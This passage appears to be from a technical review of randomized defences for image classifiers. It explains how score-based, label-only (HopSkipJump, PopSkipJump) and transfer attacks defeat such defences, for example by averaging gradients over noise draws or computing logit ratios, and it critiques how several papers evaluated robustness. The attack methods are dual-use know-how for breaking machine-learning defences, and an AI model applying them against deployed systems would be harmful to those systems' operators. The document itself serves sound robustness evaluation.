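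Dashtbani and colleagues did not test a loss of this kind. Their only adaptive attack on logit scaling was to average over repeated queries, which takes many queries to remove the random factor. For $m$ between 0.5 and 10, the standard deviation of the factor is 52% of its mean, so estimating a logit gap to within 1% takes about 2,700 queries. The ratio can be computed from one query, with no error apart from rounding. Using it should therefore make Square about as effective as it is against an undefended model, where Square succeeded on every image in their CIFAR-10 tests.

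If the service returns probabilities, rounding can prevent the attacker from computing the ratio. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability below about $e^{-103}$ becomes zero, so its logarithm can't be recovered. For the logits 8, 5 and 2, the larger gap is 6, so the attacker can compute the ratio as long as $m$ is below about 17. Every query meets this condition if $m$ lies between 0.5 and 10, but only about one in 60 does if $m$ lies between 0.5 and 1,000. If the service rounds probabilities to four decimal places, only about 12% of queries are usable even with the narrower range, and those give a coarse ratio. In the threat model of Dashtbani and colleagues, however, the service returns the scaled logits, so the attacker can compute the ratio directly.

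### Why some defenders went back to fixed rules

The ease of averaging has led some designers to give up randomness. Fu and colleagues published their Dashed Line Defense in February 2026 in a random and a deterministic version, and recommend the deterministic one. Both keep the predicted class and alter the margin $L$ between the top two scores. They divide the scale of possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$, and within the interval that starts at $b$ they return one of two values:

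$$L_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b), \qquad L_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h(L-b).$$

With $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, a true margin of 4 appears as either 4.6 or 0.6. A true margin of 3 is better for the attacker, but it appears as 3.9 or 0.9. A search that has accepted an image at 0.6 will therefore reject the better image, and will keep rejecting improvements until one is large enough to reach the next interval. The random version picks one of the two values at random on every query, while the deterministic version alternates between them across narrow bands of the true margin.

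The two versions performed almost equally in the experiments. Fu and colleagues rejected the random one because an attacker can repeat a query until both values have appeared and then keep the larger, which rises and falls with the true margin. They calculate that this takes five queries on average when both values are equally likely. The correct figure is three: one for the first value and an average of two more for the other. Needing fewer queries makes the attack easier, which strengthens their case against the random version.

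The deterministic version is also vulnerable to an informed attacker. In the example, the high values are always at least 1.8 above the start of the interval, and the low values are at most 1.8 above it. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can therefore tell from a single answer which formula produced it and solve for the true margin. An answer of 0.6 gives a margin of $(1.8-0.6)/0.3 = 4$. Fu and colleagues did not test this attack.

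They tested four search rules on ImageNet networks, using Square with 2,500 queries. The most successful rule against the deterministic defence sometimes accepted a worse image to escape traps, and it left a defended WideResNet with 60.9% accuracy. But the same rule left the undefended network with 58.1%, while the standard rule reduced that network to 1.6%. The 60.9% therefore reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence.

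Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues proposed another deterministic rule for the same reason in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026). For each query, it adjusts the returned probabilities so that the gradient they imply points away from the true one, while the top class stays the same. Over 100 steps of Square on ten CIFAR-10 images, the implied gradient was off by 25 to 28 degrees on average. In the linear model, the chance of a wrong sign is this angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 15%, which is similar to the chance with input noise of 0.02 and a step of 0.05. Unlike the error from input noise, this error stays the same when the query is repeated.

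With 1,000 queries against an ImageNet transformer, Square succeeded on 33.8% of images with this defence and 97.9% without it. Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, and both did worse than plain Square. One averages ten queries, which wastes queries on a network that always gives the same answer to the same input, and it succeeded on 24.0% of images. The other reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, and it succeeded on 30.1%.

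## Attacks that see only labels, or no outputs at all

Small changes to the original image almost never change the predicted class, so label-only attacks start from an image that the network already misclassifies and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. They gain information only at the decision boundary, where the label changes, which is also where a stochastic network's labels are least reliable.

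### How a label-only attack works

Boundary Attack, from 2018, works by trial and error. At each step it proposes a random change that brings the image closer to the original, and keeps the change only if the network still misclassifies the result. Each rejected proposal costs a query and contributes nothing. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed to need fewer queries, learns from both labels. It starts by blending the original with random noise until the label changes, then repeats three steps:

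1. Find the boundary on the straight line between the misclassified image and the original. The attack queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats.
2. Query random points close to the boundary and use their labels to estimate which direction leads most directly into the misclassified region.
3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the network misclassifies the result.

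The estimate in the second step is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $x$ is the boundary point, each $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\delta$ is the sampling radius. The label enters through $\phi$, which is 1 if the network misclassifies the point and −1 if it doesn't. This is the gradient estimate of a score-based attack with the change in score reduced to its sign. The number of directions $B$ starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

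Chen and colleagues compared their attack with Boundary Attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. After 1,000 queries, the median $\ell_2$ distance between the adversarial and original images was 0.56 for their attack and 2.78 for Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13 and 0.27.

### Random labels and the halving step

Binary search cannot recover from a wrong label. If the first label is wrong, the search discards the half that contains the boundary, and correct labels afterwards only lead it back to the first midpoint. If each label is right 70% of the time, ten halvings all go the right way with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. A majority vote of 25 queries at each step is right 98% of the time, which raises the probability of ten correct halvings to about 84% but takes 250 queries. HopSkipJump's stopping rule requires 18 halvings for an $\ell_2$ attack on a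 CIFAR-10 image, and the same vote gets all 18 right only 73% of the time.

Most noise defences give wrong labels more often near the decision boundary, whereas a constant error rate is a fair model of a faulty connection that garbles some answers. Suppose the defence adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\nu$ to the image and the boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, so a point at distance $r$ gets the wrong label with probability $\Phi(-r/\nu)$, where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. With $\nu = 0.02$, that probability is 0.6% at a distance of 0.05 and 31% at 0.01.

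The early halvings then rarely go wrong. If the search line has length 10 and crosses the boundary at right angles, and the crossing could be anywhere along the line, the average chance of a wrong label is 0.2% on the first halving, 5% on the sixth and 40% on the tenth. A mistake on the tenth misplaces the boundary by at most 0.01. Taking 25 votes at every halving therefore wastes most of them, either on points where one query would do or on differences too small to matter.

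The direction estimate suffers much more, because all its queries lie close to the boundary. If the attacker's random change has a typical size of $\mu$ per pixel value, noise on a flat boundary multiplies the number of directions needed by

$$1+\frac{\nu^2}{\mu^2}.$$

The corresponding factor for score-based attacks was $1+2\nu^2/\mu^2$, because comparing two scores involves two noise draws, while a label involves only one. HopSkipJump sets its sampling radius to the current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values. A small radius keeps the error from a curved boundary low and has no drawback on a deterministic network. But for a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1, it makes $\mu$ about 0.000006. With noise of 0.02, the attack would need about 12 million times as many queries as it would without noise to get an equally good estimate.

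### PopSkipJump

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, rebuilt HopSkipJump for classifiers with random outputs. Let $x$ be the position on the search line, from 0 at the misclassified end to 1 at the original image. They model the probability that the network returns the original class as

$$p(x) = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-4s(x-z)}},$$

where $z$ is the position of the boundary and $s$ is how sharply the labels change there. The constant $\epsilon$ is a background error rate that remains even far from the boundary. One formula therefore covers both randomly flipped labels and noise that matters only near the boundary. On the example images they plotted from MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the measured probabilities followed this shape.

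PopSkipJump replaces binary search with a Bayesian search. It assigns a probability to every combination of $z$, $s$ and $\epsilon$ on a grid, queries the point whose label is expected to give the most information about them, and updates the probabilities after each answer. The search stops when continuing it would use at least as many queries as it would save in the direction estimate that follows.

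The attack then works out how many directions it needs. Let $C$ be the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction that HopSkipJump would achieve, on average, on a deterministic network. For an image with $d$ values, matching it takes

$$n \approx \frac{C^2}{1-C^2}\cdot\frac{d-1}{\alpha^2}$$

queries, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly the labels depend on the side of the boundary. Background errors multiply $\alpha$ by $1-2\epsilon$, so an error rate of 10% requires 1.6 times as many queries and one of 30% requires 6.25 times as many.

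Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first tested the attack on an MNIST network whose labels they flipped at random. For each attack, they measured the distance from the original image to the expected classifier's boundary in the direction the attack found. The table shows this distance as a multiple of the distance the same attack achieved without flips.

| Attack | 5% of labels flipped | 10% flipped | Median queries at 10% |
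|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 1.05 | 1.08 | 17,931 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5 | 6.0 | 13,108 |
| HopSkipJump, majority of 3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 40,813 |
| Boundary Attack | 34 | 34 | 27,551 |
| Boundary Attack, majority of 3 | 32 | 32 | 82,677 |

Boundary Attack does worst because a single false label can move the image back across the boundary, and the attack has no step for returning it to the other side. Taking the majority of three labels cuts a 5% error rate to 0.7%, which still leaves about 200 false labels in a run of 27,500 votes. PopSkipJump needed 14,270 queries without flips and about a quarter more with either 5% or 10% of labels flipped. The count was nearly the same at both rates, perhaps because the implementation allowed for only two values of the background error rate.

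Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks defended by dropout, Gaussian noise on the input, or random cropping and resizing. After the same number of rounds, PopSkipJump's adversarial images were about as close to the originals as HopSkipJump's were on the undefended networks. The team concluded that these defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks.

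That conclusion doesn't account for the number of queries, which can reach a million per image at high noise levels. Chen and colleagues reported that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, HopSkipJump's 12,844 queries on the noise-free MNIST network would take seven minutes, and a million queries would take more than nine hours. The defence may be good enough against an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries. The final image also lies on the decision boundary, where the network is wrong on only about half of its random draws. An attacker who can resubmit the image will soon get an error, but one who has a single attempt needs to move it further past the boundary.

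Much of PopSkipJump's advantage comes from its larger sampling radius. On CIFAR-10 it samples at 18.5% of the current distance, nearly 570 times HopSkipJump's setting. In the flat-boundary example, noise then multiplies the number of queries needed by 37 instead of 12 million. HopSkipJump with repeated queries also improved greatly when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave it the larger radius, although PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries. The formula for $n$ seems to matter less, since on a deterministic network, using up to five times as many directions per round made little difference to the distance reached with the same total number of queries.

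### Standard label-only attacks on Random Noise Defense

Attacks that don't account for noise can make a defence look strong. In *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) ran four label-only attacks on their defence. The table gives the share of attacks that failed at noise levels of 0, 0.01 and 0.02.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
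|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, step 0.05 | 3.4 / 89.0 / 92.6% | 24.3 / 88.4 / 93.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.2 / 59.3 / 62.3% | 15.0 / 79.1 / 87.9% |
| Sign Flip | 0 / 36.0 / 54.0% | 10.5 / 75.6 / 86.4% |
| RayS | 0 / 6.0 / 21.0% | 6.7 / 28.4 / 32.6% |

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump estimate a gradient from labels near the decision boundary, while Sign Flip and RayS search at random for a better direction. HopSkipJump's failure rate on CIFAR-10 rises sharply at the lower noise level and hardly changes at the higher one, as expected if the lower level already ruins its direction estimates. Larger steps helped Sign-OPT only slightly. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered its failure rate from 92.9% to 87.0%.

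Qin and colleagues varied the step only for Sign-OPT and left the other three attacks at their fixed schedules. None of the four used voting or a noise-tolerant search, so the high failure rates mostly show how fragile these attacks are. RayS is the best test of the defence, and it still succeeded on 79% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of ImageNet images at the higher noise level. More noise made even RayS fail often. On a CIFAR-10 network fine-tuned to tolerate noise of 0.05, it failed on 56.4% of images, compared with 3.4% on the same network without noise at prediction. Byun and colleagues tested eight attacks, four of them label-only, and reported that small input noise was effective against all of them.

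### Defences that randomise only the scores

Random Logit Scaling and similar defences change the scores but never the predicted class, so a label-only attacker faces an ordinary deterministic network. Every label is correct, so repeated halving works and HopSkipJump needs no changes. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not work against such attacks. They chose to defend against score-based attacks because those can succeed with dozens of queries, whereas label-only attacks need thousands.

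At best, then, the defence forces the attacker to use a label-only attack, which takes more queries, but the difference can be small. On an undefended CIFAR-10 WideResNet, Qin and colleagues found that Square used an average of 137 queries per successful attack. Sign Flip, a label-only attack, used 222 and succeeded on every image. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where Square needed 247 queries and failed on 0.3% of images, while the label-only attack RayS needed 1,322 and failed on 6.7%. The same reasoning applies to the deterministic rules that alter the scores and keep the top class.

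### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack computes its perturbation on another network, so the target network's noise affects only the final prediction, not the search. The search also cannot stop early because one noise draw happened to cause a misclassification, so testing each image once with a fresh draw gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate.

If the attack succeeds, adversarial examples still exist within the budget despite the noise. If it also does better than a direct attack on the stochastic network, the direct attack was too weak, since a white-box attacker could have used the same images. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the two networks may have different weaknesses.

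In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe a network that computes a mean and a spread for each value in a late layer, draws the values at random, and takes a majority vote over 100 draws. They trained it adversarially and compared it with an adversarially trained deterministic network. The transferred images came from a third network with the same architecture but ordinary training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

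| Attack | Deterministic network | Stochastic network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Transfer, one gradient step | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| Transfer, seven steps of PGD | 78.9% | 76.3% |
| Square | 55.5% | 70.4% |
| Worst case of six white-box attacks | 49.8% | 51.0% |

The PGD transfer attack lowered the stochastic network's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points and the deterministic network's by only 1.7, so noise does not explain why the attack failed. It more likely failed because adversarial training had removed the ordinary network's weaknesses from both targets, although the white-box results show that many others remained. Noise does seem to have made Square's result misleading, since that attack came within six points of the white-box result on the deterministic network but fell 19 points short on the stochastic one.

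#### Switching the noise off

A better source for a transfer attack is the target itself with its noise switched off, because it has the same weights and its gradients are exact and repeatable. The perturbations should still work when the noise is on, since the noise-free setting is often much like one more random pattern, and Gao and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a few random resizing patterns worked on the rest. Addepalli and colleagues measured 50.6% accuracy under attack with the sampling switched off, almost the same as with it on. If the two modes share most of their adversarial examples, an attack on the noise-free mode should do far more damage than the third network's images, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

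However, the perturbation has to go well past the boundary. Under the flat-boundary model, an image at distance $r$ inside the misclassified region fools a network with Gaussian input noise of standard deviation $\nu$ on a fraction $\Phi(r/\nu)$ of draws. An attack that minimizes the perturbation stops at $r \approx 0$ and works only half the time. With $\nu = 0.02$, going 0.05 further raises the success rate to 99.4%. With $\nu = 0.5$, which some randomized smoothing uses, the same distance raises it to only 54%, and reaching 90% requires a distance of 0.64. PGD uses the full perturbation budget, so it is a better choice here than HopSkipJump or FAB, which look for the smallest perturbation.

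An attack can also fail because the noise-free network is a poor stand-in for the noisy one, since some networks rely on the noise they were trained with. Comparing predictions with and without noise on clean images is a quick check, although predictions that match on clean images may still differ on attacked ones.

Qin and colleagues left transfer attacks out of their evaluation, arguing that a real attacker rarely has the target's training data and so cannot build a good substitute. But they designed their defence to be added to existing networks, and the ImageNet networks in their main tests came pretrained from a public software library. Anyone who recognised such a network behind a service could download it, compute perturbations on the noise-free copy and send each one in a single query.

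## Telling robustness from hidden gradients

When an attack fails, there may be no perturbation within the budget that fools the network, or there may be one that the attack missed. The measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Under one-draw scoring, the difference can be written as

$$R_A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{P}_z\big(f(x+\delta_A;z)\text{ predicts }y\big)\Big] \;\ge\; R^* = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{P}_z\big(f(x+\delta;z)\text{ predicts }y\big)\Big].$$

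Here $R_A$ is the network's accuracy under an attack $A$ that chooses the perturbation $\delta_A$, and $R^*$ is its accuracy under the best possible attack. A defence makes a network more robust only if it raises $R^*$. If it raises only $R_A$, the adversarial examples still exist and a better attack can find them. Nobody can compute $R^*$ exactly for a large network, and each attack gives only an upper bound on it.

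Gradient obfuscation widens the gap between $R_A$ and $R^*$ by making gradients useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues use "gradient masking" for any defence that does this, and "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes this effect unavoidable. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence includes a step with no derivative. Stochastic gradients change with each draw of the noise. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

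### The five warning signs

The same paper lists five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be strictly stronger, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck in a local optimum.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker has all the information that a black-box attacker has, and more.
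3. Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so no classifier should survive.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not. Trying 100,000 random points within the budget should not work better than following the gradient.
5. A larger budget does not increase success. Every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

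Each sign is strong evidence that the attack is failing, because it violates an ordering that should hold for a good attack. The absence of all five signs is much weaker evidence that the attack works, because the orderings can also hold for an attack that is far too weak. Suppose an attack at any budget lowers accuracy only as much as a full-strength attack would at 70% of that budget. At 8/255, it leaves the accuracy that a full-strength attack would leave at 5.6/255. Its success rate still rises with the budget and eventually reaches 100%. Single-draw PGD on a noisy network can behave like this, because its gradients are right on average. Extra steps and larger budgets help it, but less than they should.

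Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients". Designers of stochastic defences still began to use the list of signs as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers in which the list is used this way.

### How Parametric Noise Injection passed

One of the eight was the paper on Parametric Noise Injection, which learns how much noise to add to each layer. Rakin and colleagues reported that the defence passed all five checks. On a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with noise on the weights, accuracy was 54.5% under a one-step attack and 45.9% under PGD, which is iterative and so expected to be stronger. Accuracy was about 75% under transfer attacks on an 18-layer network, so these were weaker than white-box attacks. PGD also became more successful as the budget grew, eventually reducing accuracy to zero.

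They did not run the random-sampling check, arguing that it applies only when gradient attacks find no adversarial examples, and PGD did break their network at larger budgets. But the check also makes sense for individual images, and at 8/255 PGD had failed on almost half the test set. Sampling around those images would probably have found little, since the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out. It could also have given a false alarm. If the network's own noise makes it misclassify an image on 0.1% of draws, 100,000 random samples will produce about 100 errors even if none of the perturbations has any effect.

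Rakin and colleagues also argued that if the network seemed robust only because single-draw gradients were inaccurate, more PGD steps should eventually have broken the defence. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps, and after 100 steps it was still higher than that of an adversarially trained network without noise.

An attack can stop improving well short of the best perturbation, because the level at which accuracy stops falling depends on the step size. Suppose a pixel's single-draw gradient has the right sign 54% of the time, as in the earlier example. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, the pixel drifts towards the correct edge of the budget, but wrong steps keep pushing it back. It settles at an average of 26% of the way to the edge, and it is no further along after a thousand steps than after a hundred. With steps of 0.5/255 it settles at 65%, and with steps of 2/255 and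 the gradient averaged over 25 draws for each step, it settles at 80%.

### The counterexample

Popovic and colleagues tested Parametric Noise Injection with averaged gradients. They trained a 50-layer residual network from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes with each of five variants of the noise, and compared each with the same network trained the same way without noise. They trained all the networks adversarially at the budget used in the test. PGD took ten steps of 1/255 and restarted five times from random points, using the gradient from one draw of the noise or the average over 25 draws at each step. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 4/255.

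| Network | No attack | One step, 25 draws | Ten steps, 1 draw | Ten steps, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free twin | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | 50.94% |
| Weight noise, one level per layer | 82.02% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Weight noise, one level per channel | 82.54% | 60.36% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Weight noise, one level per element | 79.76% | 62.86% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Activation noise, one level per layer | 82.08% | 56.90% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
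| Activation noise, one level per channel | 81.92% | 57.84% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

The twin's gradient is the same on every draw, so averaging doesn't affect it. Against ordinary PGD, every noisy network beat the twin, by 4 to 12 percentage points. When the attack averaged gradients over 25 draws, every noisy network did worse than the twin, by 3 to 8 points. The network with per-channel weight noise went from 9.4 points ahead to 8.3 behind. At a budget of 2/255, leads of 1 to 5 points became deficits of 3 to 6.

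For the three networks with weight noise, a single step that averaged the gradient over 25 noise draws lowered accuracy about as much as ten single-draw steps. On the noise-free twin, going from one step to ten lowered accuracy by almost 11 points. The noise therefore removed most of the benefit of taking more steps. The usual comparison of one-step and iterative attacks misses this because it uses one draw per step for both, and the iterative attack was still stronger under that condition.

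These results are better evidence that the noise hid adversarial examples than that it made the networks more fragile. Five restarts give a noisy network five chances to make a random error, which could exaggerate how much worse it does than its twin. The noisy networks were also more accurate on clean images, and networks often become less robust as they gain clean accuracy. The restarts cannot explain the fall from 60.38% to 42.62%, because both attacks used five.

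Random errors are less of a concern in an earlier experiment by the same team, which averaged 50 draws for each prediction. In *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021) multiplied the activations of a DeiT transformer by random factors between $1-\Delta$ and $1+\Delta$. They fine-tuned the model with adversarial training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and attacked it at 4/255.

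| Noise range $\Delta$ | No attack | PGD, 1 draw | PGD, 5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 65.04% | 27.24% | 27.24% |
| 0.1 | 65.29% | 27.86% | 27.46% |
| 0.5 | 68.65% | 31.47% | 26.58% |
| 1.0 | 70.47% | 36.38% | 24.92% |

More noise made the network look more robust to the single-draw attack. At the two higher noise levels, however, it was slightly less robust to the averaged attack than the network without noise. The team used the single-draw results in the paper's main comparison and presented the noise as an improvement in robustness. In a second table, they included the averaged attack and acknowledged that no stochastic version was significantly better than the deterministic one. They added that averaging required five times as much computation, but an attacker with enough computing power still benefits from it.

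Adv-BNN, another stochastic defence, also lost its advantage over adversarial training when the attack averaged gradients. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) tested the published model on STL-10, a dataset of images in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 0.035. The model scored 37.6% against single-draw PGD and 30.3% against PGD with averaged gradients, while an adversarially trained network without noise scored 30.6%. Part of the change from the original paper's result came from this comparison network, whose training Zimmermann had tuned to make it more robust than the original baseline. The attacks ran for 150 steps and running them for longer did not help, so an evaluator who checked only whether more steps strengthened the attack would have accepted the 37.6%.

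### Comparing stochastic defences with one another

Even a strong attack that averages over the noise cannot show whether the noise helps unless the evaluation also includes the same network without noise. Jeddi and colleagues attacked three stochastic defences on CIFAR-10 with PGD, averaged over 80 noise draws per step. Parametric Noise Injection kept 48.65% accuracy, Adv-BNN 51.19% and their own Learn2Perturb 53.34%. They concluded that none of the three suffers from obfuscated gradients. But their comparison only ranks the defences, and the ranking would be the same even if all three were less robust than the same network without noise.

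Elsewhere, the paper reports that an adversarially trained 18-layer network without noise kept 43.9% accuracy under seven steps of PGD. On that architecture, the three stochastic defences scored 49.4%, 53.6% and 56.1% without averaging. If the 80-draw results also come from that architecture, which the paper doesn't specify, averaging lowered the defences' accuracy by only 1 to 3 points and all three still beat the noise-free network. That would count in their favour, and it would conflict with the ImageNet results for Parametric Noise Injection. The two experiments differ in dataset, architecture and training. The amount of noise may matter too, since training had reduced the noise almost to zero in most layers of the small CIFAR-10 network examined earlier.

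Jeddi and colleagues also stated that Learn2Perturb passes the five checks, but one of their experiments shows a warning sign. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Because the attack has no fixed budget, it should always succeed, and it did reduce the noise-free network's accuracy to 0%. Learn2Perturb kept 83.6%, close to its accuracy on clean images. When Jeddi and colleagues required the attack to push further past the decision boundary, accuracy fell to 34.8%, probably because the standard version stops at the boundary, where a new draw of the noise can easily restore the correct prediction. The 83.6% therefore shows that the standard attack was unsuitable for a stochastic network.

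### A defence for which averaging made no difference

Averaging over noise draws does not always weaken a stochastic defence. Addepalli and colleagues used 100-step PGD to test Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing, which adds noise in a late layer. Accuracy was 54.0% with one draw per step, 54.4% with ten, and 54.6% with 50 or 100. More draws should strengthen the attack and lower accuracy, so the small increase is probably due to chance.

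The position of the noise may explain this. The network samples the late-layer values as $\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\odot\eta$, with mean $\mu(x)$, spread $\sigma(x)$ and Gaussian noise $\eta$. In the version used for the comparisons, only one linear layer follows, with weights $W$ and constants $b$. The average logits are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[W(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\odot\eta)+b\big] = W\mu(x)+b,$$

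which are exactly the logits of the network with its noise switched off. Every draw also passes through the same earlier layers, so the gradients for different draws probably have a lot in common.

The flat results here are good evidence that the noise does not hide the gradient. The defence also helped only slightly, with a worst-case white-box accuracy of 51.0%, about one percentage point above the deterministic network's.

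Two other checks in the paper are less relevant because Addepalli and colleagues ran them with the noise switched off. They showed that accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows, and that the loss after a single gradient step rises steadily with the budget. We can learn about the underlying network from these results, but not whether noise hides its gradients.

### Why a weak black-box attack proves little

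Comparing black-box and white-box attacks to detect hidden gradients assumes that the defence does not weaken the black-box attack. This is reasonable for a deterministic network whose gradients are broken but whose scores are still accurate. Random noise also affects the scores, which interferes with query attacks. Both attacks can then be weak, and the white-box attack can outperform the black-box attack even when the gradients are hidden.

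Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing shows how misleading this can be. Addepalli and colleagues took the greater success of their white-box attacks over Square as confirmation that there was no gradient masking. But Square left the stochastic network with 70.4% accuracy and the deterministic one with 55.5%, so it was much easier to beat on the stochastic network. A white-box attack that left the stochastic network with 65% would still have beaten Square and passed the check, despite being at least 14 points too weak. On the deterministic network, comparison with Square would have exposed an attack that weak.

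Rakin and colleagues tested weight noise against ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from a network's scores. ZOO succeeded on close to 80% of images against an adversarially trained network and on 57.7% when the network also had weight noise. They interpreted the difference as robustness, but noisy scores would also produce it.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) compares white-box and black-box attacks on a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards a consistent state. The oscillators start from random states, so the output varies from run to run. Without adversarial training, the network classified 86.81% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 76.63% under the white-box attacks in AutoAttack's version for random defences and 81.81%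 under Square, a black-box attack. Habibi and colleagues called this "the expected ordering when gradients are informative" and described the opposite ordering as a classic sign of gradient masking.

They state that AutoAttack averaged 20 draws per step and PGD averaged five, but they don't mention any averaging for Square or say how many queries it used. If Square used one answer per query, random starting states could have weakened it, and the five-point difference would not show that the white-box attack was strong. How much they weakened it would depend on how much the scores vary between runs.

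Perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 lowered the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the result for AutoAttack. This transfer attack had no access to the target but beat an attack with full access, which is one of the five warning signs. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack's result is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it. They also report that accuracy under PGD fell steadily, from 79.80% after ten steps to 76.10% after 100, and consider this consistent with informative gradients. But the transfer result shows that PGD still missed many adversarial examples.

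Something other than the random starting states may be hiding the gradients. A version of the network without randomness, trained with slightly different settings, kept 76.81% accuracy under attack. Its long chain of oscillator updates could be making gradients less useful even when every run is identical. Testing this version with the Square attack would distinguish real robustness from hidden gradients, because the network's scores would contain no noise.

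### Checks that can tell the difference

The most direct check is to compare the defence with the same network without noise, provided that both are tuned equally carefully. If the defence's advantage in accuracy under attack disappears when the attack averages gradients over random draws of the noise, the noise was keeping the attack from finding adversarial examples. The attack on the noise-free network doesn't need averaging, but it needs enough steps and restarts for that network's accuracy to level off. Otherwise the noise-free network could look more robust than it is. The comparison should also include accuracy on clean inputs, since noise can change this as well as accuracy under attack.

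Plotting accuracy against the number of draws per step shows whether the attack has averaged enough. The number of draws should increase by a large factor each time. In the earlier example of a whole image, going from one draw to two raises the expected effect of a step only from 8% to 11% of the maximum, which a small test could miss. An evaluator who stopped at two draws might think the curve was flat, although 100 draws would raise the effect to 68%. Popovic and colleagues used 25 draws, which was enough to overturn the claim of robustness, but more might have lowered accuracy further.

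A flat curve rules out random error in the gradient, but it doesn't show that the attack is following the right gradient. For example, PGD missed many adversarial examples against networks chosen at random from a pair, even though it used the exact expected gradient. The evaluator therefore also needs to try other losses and attacks designed for the defence.

Step size and step count need to vary together. In the single-pixel example, 40 single-draw steps of 2/255 move the pixel about a quarter of the way to the correct edge, while 40 steps of 0.5/255 move it only 20%. A sweep over step sizes at 40 steps would favour the larger step, and the results of a sweep over step counts at 2/255 would soon level off. Neither sweep would include several hundred steps of 0.5/255, which can move the pixel 65% of the way.

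Query attacks should average the outputs of repeated queries, with a larger total budget so that enough queries remain for the search. Averaging can change the result greatly, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues ran Square against noise in the hidden layers. Once further repeats stop helping, comparing Square with the white-box attack becomes informative again. Running the same attack on the twin gives a second reference point. For Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing, if repeats lowered accuracy under Square from 70.4% to near the deterministic network's 55.5%, noise in the scores would explain the gap. If accuracy stayed near 70%, something else in the network would have to explain it.

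## Attacks on defences that clean the input in many random steps

A purification defence tries to remove the perturbation from an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known example, DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first mixes the image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and then removes the noise in $T$ steps:

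$$x_T = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon, \qquad x_{t-1} = D(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z_t.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much of the image remains, $D$ is the slightly cleaner image the network computes, and $z_t$ is fresh noise. On CIFAR-10, $T$ is 100, so each draw takes 100 steps. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the defence adds noise. But too much noise destroys the content the classifier needs, so they chose an intermediate level. The proof doesn't determine how much of the perturbation's effect remains at that level, so the case for DiffPure depends on experiments.

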